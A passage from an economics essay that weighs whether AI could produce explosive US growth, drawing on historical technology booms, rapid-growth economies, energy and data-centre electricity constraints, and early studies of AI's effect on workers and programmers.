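| | 1850–1870 | 0.38 | Investing, making | 80–100 years |
| | 1870–1910 | 0.21 | Investing, making | |
| Electricity, US (Crafts) | 1899–1929 | 0.56 | All three | |
| | 1919–1929 | 0.98 | All three | About 40 years |
| Electricity, US (Bakker and colleagues) | 1919–1929 | 0.23 | Making, using | |
| Computers, US (Byrne and colleagues) | 1974–1995 | 0.77 | Investing, making | |
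| | 1995–2004 | 1.50 | Investing, making | 25–35 years |
| | 2004–2012 | 0.64 | Investing, making | |
| Computers, US (Jorgenson and Stiroh) | 1995–1998 | 1.07 | Investing, making | |
| Computers, US (Oliner and Sichel's data, in Crafts) | 1996–2000 | 1.86 | Investing, making | |

The length of each delay depends on which invention it is measured from. Goldman Sachs's economists use shorter delays of 20 years because they measure from the electric motor and the personal computer to the start of each boom.

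In these estimates, a single technology added at best roughly 1 to 1.5 percentage points a year to growth over a decade, and nearly 2 points a year over five years. The highest figure, 1.86 points for computers, covers only the five strongest years of the boom. It measures growth in total output rather than output per hour, but this makes little difference, since a later version of the same data gives 1.79 points for output per hour from 1996 to 2001.

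That limit could be too low for computers because it leaves out gains from using them in new ways. TFP growth in the rest of business rose by 0.77 points after 1995. If computers caused all of that rise, their contribution from 1995 to 2004 would be about 2.3 points a year. This assumption is extreme, but it shows how much the limit depends on a gain that economists have not measured. The comparison with steam and electricity slightly favors computers, though, because US statisticians adjust computer prices for improvements in quality. Crafts estimates that this adds a little under 0.2 points to computers' contribution before 1995, and no such adjustment exists for steam engines or electric motors.

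The amount that investment in a new technology adds to growth is roughly the equipment's share of national income multiplied by the equipment's growth rate. This amount is limited because new equipment usually grows quickly while its share is tiny and slowly once its share is large. British railway capital per worker grew by 23 per cent a year between 1830 and 1850, but railway profits were only 0.6 per cent of GDP, so the investment added 0.14 percentage points a year to growth. Between 1870 and 1910 the profits were 2.7 per cent of GDP, but railway capital per worker grew by just 0.4 per cent a year and added 0.01 points. For investment in one technology to add 5 points a year, the equipment would have to earn, say, 10 per cent of national income while its quantity grew by 50 per cent a year.

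A technology's contribution to growth is also larger than the acceleration it brings, because some of its gains replace those from older technologies and from its own earlier versions. Information technology contributed 1.50 percentage points a year from 1995 to 2004, but it had already been contributing 0.77, so it raised growth by 0.73 points. Forecasters who cite the computer boom to add 1.5 points to the present trend are assuming that AI will match the whole acceleration in US productivity after 1995. Byrne and colleagues trace about half of that acceleration to making computers and investing in them.

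### Why AI could be different

AI may spread faster than its predecessors. The delay before the peak shrank from steam to electricity to computers, and many firms can use AI on computers and networks they already own. The University of Sussex's *AI’s emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers*, which summarises later work by Crafts, gives three causes of past delays: the technology improved gradually, equipment took time to become cheap, and firms took time to reorganise. AI could shorten the first two delays considerably, but it is less clear that AI would shorten the third, which was the main obstacle in David's account of electricity.

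Faster adoption could push growth above the historical limit even if AI raised productivity no more in total than earlier technologies did. An extra 1.5 percentage points of growth a year for nine years left US output per hour about 14 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been. If firms had made the same gain in five years, it would have added about 2.7 points a year, but the boom would have ended sooner.

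AI may also speed up research, and growth accounting for a single technology would miss most of that effect. In *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, Crafts (2021) argues that the most important part of the Industrial Revolution was "the 'invention of a new method of invention'", which raised the rate of technological progress in the long run. Crafts thinks AI may be the basis for a fourth industrial revolution because it could make research more productive.

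His own figures suggest that such a change can be slow. British TFP growth rose from about zero in 1760–1780 to 0.3 per cent a year in 1780–1831 and 0.75 per cent in 1831–1873. This lasting gain was much larger than the contribution growth accounting attributes to steam engines alone, but it took most of a century and was still under one percentage point. But if AI can do research by itself, the British experience is a poor guide to how fast progress could accelerate.

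AI may differ most from earlier technologies because it could replace thinking as well as physical effort. Even at its peak, income from steam engines and railways together made up less than 5 per cent of British income. Small income shares limited how much railways and computers could add to growth. Workers earn about 60 per cent of US income, so machines that could do most of their work would not face that limit.

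David's comparison of computers with electricity has held up fairly well. The computer boom began about five years after he published it, and *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution* defends it against sceptics who argued that electrification and computerisation had little in common. But this success only supports using electricity to predict the effects of other technologies that leave most work to people.

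Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, accepts that important technologies usually change economies gradually. But he thinks that if AI replaced human labour in most fields, the closest parallels would be the Industrial Revolution as a whole and the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming. Two cases are too few for a forecast, and nobody measured output during the Neolithic Revolution. The modest contributions of steam, electricity and computers therefore neither rule out explosive growth from AI that does most human work nor provide evidence for it.

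## How some economies have grown at 7 to 20 per cent a year

No single technology has added more than about two percentage points a year to growth over a decade, but several economies have grown by 7 to 20 per cent a year. They did so by putting idle people to work, moving farmers into factories, copying foreign technology or building up capital from a low base. The double-digit growth that Trump has suggested therefore has precedents, including one in the United States.

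### The United States from 1941 to 1943

US output grew by 17.7 per cent in 1941, 18.9 per cent in 1942 and 17.0 per cent in 1943, according to the official data in FRED's *Real Gross Domestic Product*. Over those three years, the economy grew by 64 per cent.

The United States began its wartime expansion with many people out of work. Unemployment fell from about 16 per cent in the spring of 1940 to 1.6 per cent at the end of 1943, according to FRED's *Unemployment Rate for United States*. *World War II and the Ending of the Depression* reports that civilian employment rose by eight million between 1939 and 1944, to about 54 million. Over the same period the armed forces grew from 330,000 to roughly 11 million, and the national accounts count their pay as output. The total number of people working or serving rose by about 40 per cent.

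People also worked longer. The average week in manufacturing rose from about 38 hours to 45. If hours across the whole economy rose by half as much, or about 10 per cent, the growth from 1939 to 1944 divides roughly as follows:

| Source of growth, 1939–1944 | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| More people working or serving | A little over half |
| Longer hours | About 15% |
| Everything else, including new factories, productivity and errors in measurement | About a third |

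The government bought much of the additional output. War spending rose from $3.6 billion in 1940 to $93.4 billion in 1944, when it made up more than two-fifths of the economy, and the government paid for over three-quarters of new factories and equipment, according to Jaworski and Fishback's *World War II* (2014). The government stopped civilian car production in February 1942, and housing starts fell from 533,200 in 1941 to 114,600 in 1944. The economic historian Robert Higgs disputes in *Wartime Prosperity* that the war years were prosperous.

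The growth figures are uncertain because nobody knows how much weapons prices rose. Field (2025), in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, uses two bombers to show why. The B-29 cost about three times as much as the older B-24, but flew further and carried more. If one B-29 was worth three B-24s, bomber prices had not risen, but if it was worth only two, prices had risen by half and real output was correspondingly lower. Wartime statisticians lacked the data to decide, so they assumed that munitions prices were flat.

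Even a large error in the price statistics would explain only a small part of the boom. Suppose war goods were 40 per cent of output in 1944 and their true prices were 20 per cent higher than those used in the statistics. Measured real GDP for that year would then be about 7 per cent too high, and correcting it would lower average growth from 1940 to 1944 from 15 to 13 per cent a year.

Economists disagree about whether the war made the economy more productive. Robert Gordon argues that it did, because factories learned to make ships and aircraft with far less labour and kept that knowledge afterwards. Field finds that TFP in manufacturing fell by 1.4 per cent a year between 1941 and 1948, after rising by about 3 per cent a year from 1929 to 1941. He accepts that shipyards and aircraft plants learned quickly, but what they learned to make was largely what the country stopped buying in 1945.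 Aircraft, ships and other transport equipment apart from cars rose from 2.2 per cent of manufacturing output in 1941 to 20.7 per cent in 1944, then fell to 2.7 per cent by 1948. Manufacturers scrapped most of the specialised machine tools.

In *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output* (2018), Field also objects to Gordon's choice of dates. Gordon measures TFP growth from 1940, when many factories were half idle and productivity was therefore low, and gets about 3.4 per cent a year for the decade. Field calculates that growth from 1941 to 1948 cannot have exceeded 2.6 per cent a year, slightly less than in the 1930s.

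His result for manufacturing is fairly solid, because it compares two peacetime years and so avoids the worst of the price problem. His larger claim is that the war reduced the economy's capacity. The war killed 405,000 Americans and almost stopped the building of roads, bridges and sewers. But productivity outside manufacturing still rose, so the claim also depends on assuming that, without the war, productivity would have kept growing as it had in the 1930s, which nobody can check. Output did fall after the war, by 11.6 per cent in 1946, and in 1948 it was still below its 1943 level.

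### Recovery and catch-up in Japan and Western Europe

A country wrecked by war can grow very fast for a few years, because its people still have their skills and repairing one railway can allow a dozen undamaged factories to start producing again. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that West German output per person grew by more than 15 per cent a year from 1947 to 1950, but was still well below its pre-war level in 1950.

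Growth stayed high after the repairs were finished. According to Maddison's figures, output per person grew by about 8 per cent a year in Japan, 5 per cent in West Germany and 2.5 per cent in the United States from 1950 to 1973. Japan began with about a fifth of the US level and West Germany with about two-fifths, and both ended at around 70 per cent. Growth in Japan's output per person then slowed to about 3 per cent a year.

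*How Japan's Economy Grew So Fast* (1976), by Edward Denison and William Chung, breaks down Japan's growth of 8.8 per cent a year from 1953 to 1971. It attributes 1.9 percentage points to labour, 2.1 to capital, 1.9 to larger markets and factories, and 2.0 to new knowledge, much of it from abroad. It attributes another point to better use of workers, mostly by moving them off farms and out of tiny family businesses. The combination of these five sources explains Japan's fast growth better than any single policy does.

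### East Asia and the argument over productivity

Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan grew for longer still, with output per person rising by 6 to 7 per cent a year for two and a half decades, according to Alwyn Young's *The Tyranny of Numbers* (1994). Sarel calculates in *Growth in East Asia* (1995) that the average Korean in 1990 was 638 per cent richer than his parents had been in 1960. Outside Asia the average gain was 72 per cent.

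Young found surprisingly little productivity growth behind this. The economies were growing by 8 to 10 per cent a year, but he estimated TFP growth at close to zero in Singapore, 1.7 per cent in South Korea, 2.1 in Taiwan and 2.3 in Hong Kong, according to The National Interest's *Is Asia's High Growth Era Over?*. More people had jobs, workers had more schooling and had moved from farms to factories, and the share of income invested had risen sharply everywhere except Hong Kong.

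Paul Krugman made these results famous in *The Myth of Asia's Miracle* (1994), which compared the region with the Soviet Union of the 1950s. His main example was Singapore, whose economy grew by 8.5 per cent a year from 1966 to 1990, which he attributed to "perspiration rather than inspiration" (reprinted in The Irish Times, *Fading smiles on the faces of the tigers*). The share of Singaporeans with jobs rose from 27 to 51 per cent, and investment rose from 11 to more than 40 per cent of output. The rise in employment accounts for about 2.7 percentage points of the 6.6 per cent annual growth in output per person. Singapore could not double the employed share again, so Krugman expected growth to slow.

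Other economists thought the estimates were too low. World Bank economists credited productivity with a third of growth in a wider group of Asian economies, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *The Not-So-Miraculous 'Asian Miracle'*. Yasuba (2001) argued in *Beyond Krugman's Myth of Asia's Miracle* that TFP growth was not low when properly interpreted.

The estimates depend heavily on the weight given to capital. In an example with figures close to Singapore's, output grows by 8.7 per cent a year, capital by 11.5 and labour, adjusted for schooling, by 5.7. With a capital share of 0.49, TFP growth is about 0.2 per cent, and with a share of one third it is 1.1. Chang-Tai Hsieh raised a deeper doubt in *What Explains the Industrial Revolution in East Asia?* (2002). If Singapore had simply accumulated capital, the return on capital should have fallen steeply, but Hsieh found no such fall. His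 estimate of productivity growth there was more than two percentage points a year above Young's.

The same argument arises over the Chinese figures. Xiaodong Zhu's *Understanding China's Growth* (2012) estimates that output per person grew by about 8 per cent a year from 1978 to 2007, and TFP by about 3.2 per cent. Ordinary growth accounting would attribute 40 per cent of the growth in output per person to TFP, but Zhu attributes almost 80 per cent to it, arguing that companies would not have invested so much if productivity had not risen. Young's *Gold into Base Metals* (2003) puts TFP growth outside farming at only 1.4 per cent a year between 1978 and 1998. He argues that Chinese firms understated inflation, which raised measured growth outside farming by 2.5 percentage points a year.

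By either account, moving workers out of farming contributed a lot to growth. Suppose 70 per cent of workers are farmers, as in China in 1978, and a factory worker produces four times as much as a farmer. If 1 per cent of the workforce moves from farms to factories each year, output initially rises by about 1.6 per cent a year, even if neither farms nor factories become more productive.

Hsieh and Zhu make a good case that Krugman understated the productivity gains. But this gives little reason to expect that a rich country could repeat the growth, because much of the productivity growth came from adopting methods that already worked elsewhere.

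### Ireland in 2015

Irish GDP rose by 26.3 per cent in 2015 on the first full estimate. MerrionStreet's *Significant GNP increase in 2015* (2016) gives the government's earlier figure as 7.8 per cent. The OECD's *Irish GDP up by 26 per cent in 2015* (2016) attributes the rise mainly to multinational companies that had moved intellectual property to Ireland, largely because of its low corporation tax. Once an Irish subsidiary owns a patent, much of the income from products made with it counts as Irish output, even if a contractor makes them in another country.

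Khder and colleagues point out that neither employment nor new physical capital rose to match the growth in GDP. The Irish government told parliament that these changes had "little, if any, impact on actual output and income developments" (Oireachtas, 2016). Ireland had some real growth that year, but the 26 per cent figure does not show how fast an economy can expand its production. Relocating intellectual property could not raise US GDP by a similar percentage. A quarter of US GDP is about $7.5 trillion a year, and there is not nearly enough foreign intellectual property to add that much.

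### The record for a frontier economy

The United States has been the largest frontier economy for over a century. The table shows its growth in output per person over several decades, calculated from FRED's *Real gross domestic product (chain-type quantity index)* and *Population*.

| Decade | Growth in output per person (% a year) | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 1933–1943 | 9.4 | From the bottom of the Depression to the wartime boom |
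| 1940–1950 | 4.1 | Unemployment near 15% at the start |
| 1958–1968 | 3.5 | From a recession to a boom |
| 1963–1973 | 3.2 | Fairly normal employment at both ends |
| 2015–2025 | 1.8 | Fairly normal employment at both ends |

The 9.4 per cent is the highest figure, but it reflects recovery from a slump and mobilisation for war. Without either, the record is a little over 3 per cent a year. Britain grew more slowly than that when it led the world. Some small rich countries have grown faster for a decade through oil or by attracting foreign companies, which a country the size of the United States could not do on the same scale.

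If output per person grew as fast as it did in 1963–1973 and the population grew by 0.3 per cent a year, GDP would grow by about 3.5 per cent a year. Even that would be harder now, because in the 1960s employment grew faster than the population, which added about 0.4 percentage points a year to growth in output per person. The latest figure for growth in output per person, from FRED's *Real gross domestic product per capita*, is 1.8 per cent for the year to the third quarter of 2026.

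The sources of faster growth elsewhere are mostly unavailable:

| Source | Where it helped | United States now |
|---|---|---|
| Idle workers | United States, 1940: unemployment about 16% | 4.4% at the end of 2025 |
| People without jobs who could take one | Singapore, 1966: 27% of the population employed | Nearly half employed |
| Farm workers to move | China, 1978: about 70% of workers | Under 2% |
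| Foreign technology to copy | Japan, 1950: a fifth of US output per person | Already at the frontier in most industries |
| Little capital at the start | Singapore, 1966: investment 11% of output | Capital worth three times GDP |

### Whether AI could supply what is missing

People who expect explosive growth can reply that AI would bring back these sources of growth. Machines that do people's jobs would add to the workforce much as migrants from the countryside did, but without the limit that led Krugman to expect East Asia to slow. AI could also reopen the technology gap by moving the best methods far ahead of what most companies do. Ordinary American firms would then have something to copy, as Japanese firms had in 1950.

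The reply is good, and it means we cannot treat the record of 3 per cent growth as a law of nature. But the comparison with East Asia holds only under demanding conditions.

Increasing a workforce of 165 million by 10 per cent a year with machine workers would take 16.5 million of them in the first year and a total of about 100 million over five years. They would have to do whole jobs, including physical ones. An AI system that replaces an accountant adds only the cost saving to total output until the accountant finds other work, whereas a farmer who moved to a Chinese factory added to output straight away.

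Somebody would also have to pay for them, and for the buildings and equipment they use. Unless this capital were cheaper or more productive than today's, growth of 10 per cent a year would require investing about 45 per cent of GDP, at least as much as Singapore invested and double the present US share.

Growth of 7 per cent a year doubles output per person in about ten years. Companies would therefore need methods at least twice as productive as today's, in hospitals and on building sites as well as in software, soon enough to install them within the decade. Japanese engineers could visit a working American plant and buy a licence, but in an economy that already uses the best technology, someone has to get the first plant working.

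The investment is the easiest part to imagine, because the wartime United States shifted more than two-fifths of its output to new uses in about four years. But its factories were building aircraft designed before Pearl Harbor, and millions of people were ready to take the jobs.

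## How much growth more domestic energy can bring

America's war economy and East Asia's factories used far more energy as they grew, and the Trump administration expects plentiful domestic energy to help the United States grow faster now. It argues that cheap energy raises growth by itself, because every business pays for fuel and power, and that AI can raise growth only if data centres get enough electricity. Energy is too small a part of the economy for cheaper energy alone to raise growth much, but a shortage of electricity could delay a big AI boom by years.

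### What cheaper energy adds

According to the U.S. Energy Information Administration, Americans spent 4.8 per cent of GDP on energy in 2020 and 5.6 per cent in 2021. The share rose to 6.7 per cent in 2022, when fuel prices jumped. With a share of 5 per cent, Hulten's theorem gives the effect of a 20 per cent fall in the cost of energy:

0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01, or 1 per cent of GDP

This is a level effect, which would add 0.1 percentage points a year to growth if the fall took ten years. Extra investment in response could raise the total gain to about 1.7 per cent.

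The calculation assumes that companies learn to produce energy with fewer workers and less equipment. If the price falls instead because the government subsidises fuel or drillers accept lower profits, energy users gain roughly what taxpayers or drillers lose, and GDP hardly changes.

### Why losing energy hurts more

Hulten's theorem treats all industries with the same sales as equally important. Electricity producers and the retailer Walmart both have sales of about 4 per cent of US GDP, but losing most of the country's electricity would plainly do more damage than losing most of its Walmarts. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, correct the theorem for large changes by averaging the industry's share of GDP before and after:

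change in output ≈ average share × change in the industry's productivity

When an input that is hard to replace becomes scarce, its share of GDP rises, so each further loss does more harm. Its share falls as it becomes plentiful, and further increases then add less to GDP.

They apply the formula to the oil shocks of the 1970s. World oil production fell about 13 per cent below its trend between 1973 and 1980, while spending on crude oil rose from 1.8 to 7.6 per cent of world GDP. The estimated loss is 0.23 per cent of world output using the initial share of 1.8 per cent, and 0.61 per cent using the average share of 4.7 per cent. The 13 per cent is disputable because it depends on what production would otherwise have been, but using the average share multiplies the estimated loss by about 2.6 whatever the size of the fall.

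The next table applies the same idea to an economy that spends 5 per cent of GDP on energy. Baqaee and Farhi use an elasticity of 0.5 between bought-in inputs, such as energy, and a firm's own labour and capital.

| Change in the cost of producing energy | Output, energy needed in fixed proportion (%) | Output, elasticity of 0.5 (%) | Output, constant share of spending (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by 20% | +1.0 | +1.1 | +1.1 |
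| Halves | +2.6 | +3.0 | +3.5 |
| Falls to zero | +5.3 | +10.8 | No limit |
| Doubles | −4.8 | −4.0 | −3.4 |
| Rises tenfold | −31 | −19 | −11 |

Even free energy would therefore raise output by only 5 to 11 per cent in the first two cases, or 0.5 to 1 percentage points a year for a decade. In the first months of a shortage, losses would be larger than the table shows, because the figures assume that workers and equipment can move into energy production. For a country that already has reliable power, avoiding a serious shortage is worth more than making energy somewhat cheaper.

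### Energy in the Industrial Revolution

Some economic historians think energy mattered much more to industrialisation than its share of costs implies. David Stern and Astrid Kander tested this with long-run Swedish data in *The Role of Energy in the Industrial Revolution and Modern Economic Growth* (2012). They added energy to a standard growth model and estimated an elasticity of substitution of about 0.65 between energy and labour and capital combined. That is low enough for scarce energy to limit output however many workers and machines a country has. They found that growing energy supplies explain much of Sweden's growth before 1950, but improvements in what workers could do mattered more afterwards.

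On this account, energy's share of costs is small today because energy became plentiful. The British historian E. A. Wrigley calculated that by 1850, replacing coal with wood would have required woodland covering about one and a half times the area of England and Wales. Growth accounting attributes at most about 0.4 percentage points of growth a year to steam, but it doesn't estimate what would have happened without coal.

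In *Coal and the Industrial Revolution* (2007), Gregory Clark and David Jacks argue that Britain could have imported wood or fuel at a modest cost, so having its own coal added little to its income. Their argument weakens the case for domestic coal more than the case for energy in general, since Britain would still have needed fuel from somewhere.

Stern and Kander's result gives little support to the claim that more energy would speed up US growth now. In their model, the benefit of additional energy shrinks as energy becomes plentiful. More energy would matter again if AI increased demand for electricity faster than companies could build power stations.

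### Shale and Guyana

The United States has already had one large energy boom. From about 2008, companies used horizontal drilling and hydraulic fracturing to extract oil and gas from shale rock. US crude oil production rose by about 70 per cent between 2010 and 2015 alone, yet estimates of the effect on GDP are close to what the cost share suggests:

| Study | Estimated gain | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
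| Congressional Budget Office, 2014 | About 0.7% of GDP by 2020, 0.9% by 2040 | Shale oil and gas |
| Hausman and Kellogg, 2015 | About 0.3% of GDP a year | Benefit to US gas users minus losses to producers, by 2013 |
| Yücel and Plante, 2019 | 1% of GDP by 2015 | Shale oil |

Yücel and Plante, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, estimate that shale oil accounted for a tenth of US growth from 2010 to 2015. That is about 0.2 percentage points a year, during a boom that made the country the world's largest oil producer. The studies measure different things, so their results cannot be added together, but none suggests a gain of several per cent of GDP.

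Oil can add far more to growth in a very small economy. Guyana, a South American country of about 800,000 people, began pumping oil offshore in December 2019. International Monetary Fund figures show that its GDP grew by roughly 43 per cent in 2020, 20 per cent in 2021, 63 per cent in 2022, 34 per cent in 2023 and 44 per cent in 2024. That is an average of about 40 per cent a year, and it made the economy more than five times its 2019 size by 2024.

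Guyana produced around 600,000 barrels of oil a day in 2024, or three-quarters of a barrel per inhabitant. To match that rate per person, the United States would have to produce about 255 million barrels a day, roughly two and a half times world consumption. Much of Guyana's new GDP goes to foreign companies. Their contract lets them take up to three-quarters of revenue to recover their costs, plus half of what remains. The government gets about 14.5 per cent at first, including a 2 per cent royalty. Guyana is one of the few recent examples of explosive growth that involved real production, but that growth relied on foreign companies' technology and on export sales.

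### The administration's estimates

The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Economic Benefits of Unleashing American Energy* (2025) estimates that energy policy could raise GDP by 0.56 to 1.90 per cent by 2035, or by 0.31 to 1.23 per cent if deregulation is excluded. The second range works out to 0.03 to 0.12 percentage points a year over ten years, which matches the growth that the administration attributes to energy policy apart from deregulation.

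| Policy | Council's estimate of the effect on GDP (%) |
|---|---|
| Letting offshore wells draw on several reservoirs at once | 0.03–0.13 by 2035 |
| More drilling on federal land | 0.025–0.11 "per year" |
| More exports of liquefied natural gas | 0.03 by 2035 |
| Less regulation of energy | 0.25–0.67 by 2035 |

The first three rows add up to about 0.09 to 0.27 per cent. They reach the council's total only if the gain from federal land counts about ten times, once for each year of the decade. But that gain is a one-time increase in the level of GDP. The council assumes that faster permits raise US oil production by 1.5 per cent and gas production by 1.1 per cent over the decade, then multiplies these increases by the industry's share of GDP. Counting the gain once reduces the contribution to growth to 0.01 to 0.03 percentage points a year, or 0.03 to 0.09 with deregulation.

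The upper estimates are also doubtful. Oil and gas production was worth 1.6 per cent of GDP in 2024, but the council bases its upper figures on 8 per cent, which includes related investment, royalties and jobs. Hulten's theorem already allows for effects on other industries, so 1.6 per cent is the right share to use. The council also treats extra oil as if it required no extra workers or rigs. Its offshore and federal-land measures together would raise US oil production by about 3 per cent. Shale raised production by about 70 per cent and added roughly 1 per cent to GDP, so it is hard to believe that these much smaller measures would add 1.23 per cent.

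According to CRFB, energy reform was one of the policies behind the council's earlier projection of 4 per cent growth. Even on the council's own figures, it accounts for very little of the increase from 2 to 4 per cent.

These estimates leave out the climate costs of burning more fossil fuel. In Ye and colleagues' model, with little effort to cut emissions, these costs offset about a fifth of AI's economic gains if AI resembles earlier information technology, and about a quarter if it brings another industrial revolution.

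### The oil-price rise of 2026

Higher oil prices in 2026 tested whether domestic production protects the economy. The war in Iran was under way when the Economic Report appeared in April (Deseret News, 2026). The United States has exported more petroleum than it has imported since 2020, so the country earns more from foreigners when prices rise, but American drivers still pay roughly the world price.

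The United States uses about 20 million barrels of petroleum a day, and its exports exceed its imports by two to three million barrels a day. If the price rises by $10 a barrel for a year, American users pay about $73 billion more, or 0.24 per cent of GDP. Most of that goes to American producers. The country gains only about $9 billion from foreigners through its net exports, or 0.03 per cent of GDP. This gain raises national income but not real GDP, which excludes price changes.

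When oil prices rise, real GDP can grow if companies drill more, but households usually cut other spending sooner. *Lower Oil Prices and the US Economy* (Christiane Baumeister and Lutz Kilian, 2016) found that the price collapse of 2014 to 2016 had almost no net effect on US growth, because cuts in oil companies' investment roughly offset the extra consumer spending. A price rise may therefore also do less damage than it did when the country imported much of its oil. However, more domestic drilling cannot protect American exporters from a shortage that reduces output abroad.

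### Getting electricity to data centres

The White House's *Achieving Energy Dominance to Power American Prosperity* (2026), the Report's chapter on energy, puts more weight on electricity for AI. It warns that the country will not get the full productivity gains from AI without a reliable supply. A data centre produces nothing without electricity, so this claim does not depend on energy's share of GDP.

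US data centres used 4.4 per cent of the country's electricity in 2023. The Council of Economic Advisers cites estimates that their share will reach 6.7 to 12 per cent by 2028, which would raise their annual use by 150 to 400 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours). The country generates about 4,300 TWh a year. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the International Energy Agency estimated that US data centres used about 180 TWh in 2024 and expected their annual use to rise by another 240 TWh by 2030. The US Department of Energy expects data centres to need another 50 gigawatts (GW) of power by 2030, half of the total increase in demand. Data centres drawing 50 GW continuously would use 438 TWh a year.

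The grid may not be ready in time. At the end of 2024, power projects totalling more than 2,000 GW were waiting to connect, with a median wait of three years. Developers have historically completed only 14 per cent of queued capacity. At that rate, the White House expects about 200 GW of new capacity by 2030, which it calculates would supply an average of only 58 GW after allowing for hours without sun or wind. That estimate is too high because it counts batteries as if they generated electricity. Without them, the average is nearer 50 GW, about half the expected increase in demand.

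Gas power stations could run at any hour, but buyers wait three to five years for a gas turbine and two to four for a transformer. Texas also paused grid approvals in 2026. A company can avoid waiting for a grid connection by building its own gas power station next to its data centre, but it still has to wait for the turbines.

The administration has shortened environmental reviews from more than two years to 28 days or less, delayed the closure of old power stations and encouraged new nuclear reactors. These measures should help, but the reactors will add little before 2030. The administration is also ending tax credits for wind and solar power, which by its own calculation would supply about two-thirds of the electricity from the new generators. It argues that fewer speculative projects will shorten the queue. Critics expect limits on wind and solar to raise electricity prices (Dabbs, 2025,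 *White House report extols fossil fuels as economic engine*). Their case is stronger for the next few years because gas turbines are so scarce.

The Council of Economic Advisers estimates that electricity prices will be 9 to 58 per cent higher if demand rises by 12 per cent by 2030 and nobody builds low-cost power stations to meet it. The range is wide because economists disagree about how quickly gas producers respond to higher prices. Other businesses and households would pay much of the extra cost, even if they gained little from AI.

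### How much electricity AI workers would need

Whether these delays limit growth depends on how much electricity an AI system needs to do a person's work. Nobody knows, but a simple calculation gives a range. A modern server rack uses up to 120 kilowatts, and one common design holds 72 AI chips. Adding a fifth for cooling brings the total to about 2 kilowatts per chip. The table is based on the assumptions that an AI worker matches a person's output per hour and that a full-time person works 1,800 hours a year.

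The last column uses the 16.5 million machine workers that would enlarge the US workforce by 10 per cent in one year.

| Chips needed per AI worker | Electricity per hour of work (kWh) | Full-time workers that 50 GW could match (millions) | Average power for 16.5 million workers (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1,200 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 2 | 120 | 7 |
| 10 | 20 | 12 | 68 |
| 100 | 200 | 1.2 | 680 |

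Erdil and Besiroglu's guess about the brain's computing power implies about one chip per worker. Today's chatbots may need less, because one chip can serve many users at once. Google reported in 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini model used 0.24 watt-hours. But an AI system that works on a hard problem for hours processes much more text than a chatbot answering a short question, and it may make several attempts. Companies also need power to train models and run experiments, so they could not devote all 50 GW to this work.

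With one chip per worker, there would be enough electricity for most of the growth that the middle group of forecasters expects. Doing the quarter of US work that Goldman Sachs' economists think AI could automate would take about 17 GW, well within the planned expansion. With ten chips per worker it would take about 170 GW, and a shortage of power would delay the gains well into the 2030s. The cost of electricity would matter less than the quantity, because at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour ten chips would use only $1.60 of electricity an hour, far below a typical wage.

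Better technology could relax the limit quickly. If the computing needed for a given task kept falling by two-thirds a year, as it has recently, one chip could do the work of ten in about two years. But so far, AI companies have used much of the efficiency gain to build larger models and give them harder tasks. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI found that electricity was likely to be the tightest limit on the size of training runs, but would still allow a run about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's by 2030.

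Explosive growth would be harder to power, because robots, factories and homes would need electricity as well. US electricity generation hardly grew for two decades while GDP rose by about 2 per cent a year, so the electricity used per dollar of output fell by about 2 per cent a year. China increased generation by 5 to 10 per cent a year or more over the same period. If the United States increased generation by 10 per cent a year and electricity use per dollar kept falling at the same rate, GDP could grow by about 12 per cent a year. Growth of 30 per cent would need about 27 per cent more electricity every year, unless AI made the economy much less dependent on electricity rather than more dependent on it.

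## What studies of workers and firms have found

Data centres can use a lot of electricity without adding much to growth if little of what AI produces reaches paying customers. In studies of AI at work, the largest gains are on single tasks, such as drafting a reply or writing a piece of code, and the effect on a firm's sales is smaller. Programmers who adopted the newest tools wrote several times as much code. Yet executives at nearly 6,000 firms estimate that AI raised their sales per employee by an average of 0.3 per cent in three years.

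### Gains on single tasks

The best-known workplace study, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, followed about 5,000 customer service agents at a software company. In 2020 and 2021 the company gradually introduced an assistant that ran on GPT-3 and suggested replies during online chats. The economists compared agents who had the assistant with agents still waiting for it, and found that it raised the number of problems solved per hour by 14 per cent, the figure Acemoglu used. New and less skilled agents gained most, and the best agents hardly gained.

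Even a gain of that size in one job makes little difference to a whole firm. An agent who solves 14 per cent more problems an hour can do the same amount of work in about 12 per cent fewer hours. If support staff earn a tenth of the firm's wages, the firm saves about 1.2 per cent of its wage bill. It sells no more software unless better support attracts customers.

A trial by METR showed that AI could also slow people down. In early 2025, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. When they could, they mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed, but the programmers believed afterwards that it had made them about 20 per cent faster. Their mistake is a good reason to distrust studies that simply ask people how much time AI saves them.

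METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that AI was probably speeding programmers up by then, but that it couldn't reliably measure by how much. Many participants held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, so the trial probably missed some of the work where AI helped most. Both the customer service result and the 19 per cent slowdown are out of date, because they come from tools several generations old.

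### From code to finished software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked gains from AI through successive stages of production, using data on more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. Programmers save their work in small bundles called commits. They submit finished changes as a pull request, which colleagues check before merging it into the project, and they occasionally package the project as a release for users.

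The three economists compared each programmer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier. Fewer people used AI then, so the comparison group is less likely to include programmers who used it privately. The table shows the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption for three generations of tools. Autocomplete, studied in 2022, suggests code as a person types. The other two generations, studied in 2025, are agents that write code alongside a programmer, such as Claude Code, and agents that complete tasks on their own.

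| Stage | Autocomplete (%) | Agents alongside a programmer (%) | Agents working alone (%) | All three added (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228 | 741 | 658 | 1,628 |
| Commits | 36 | 109 | 34 | 179 |
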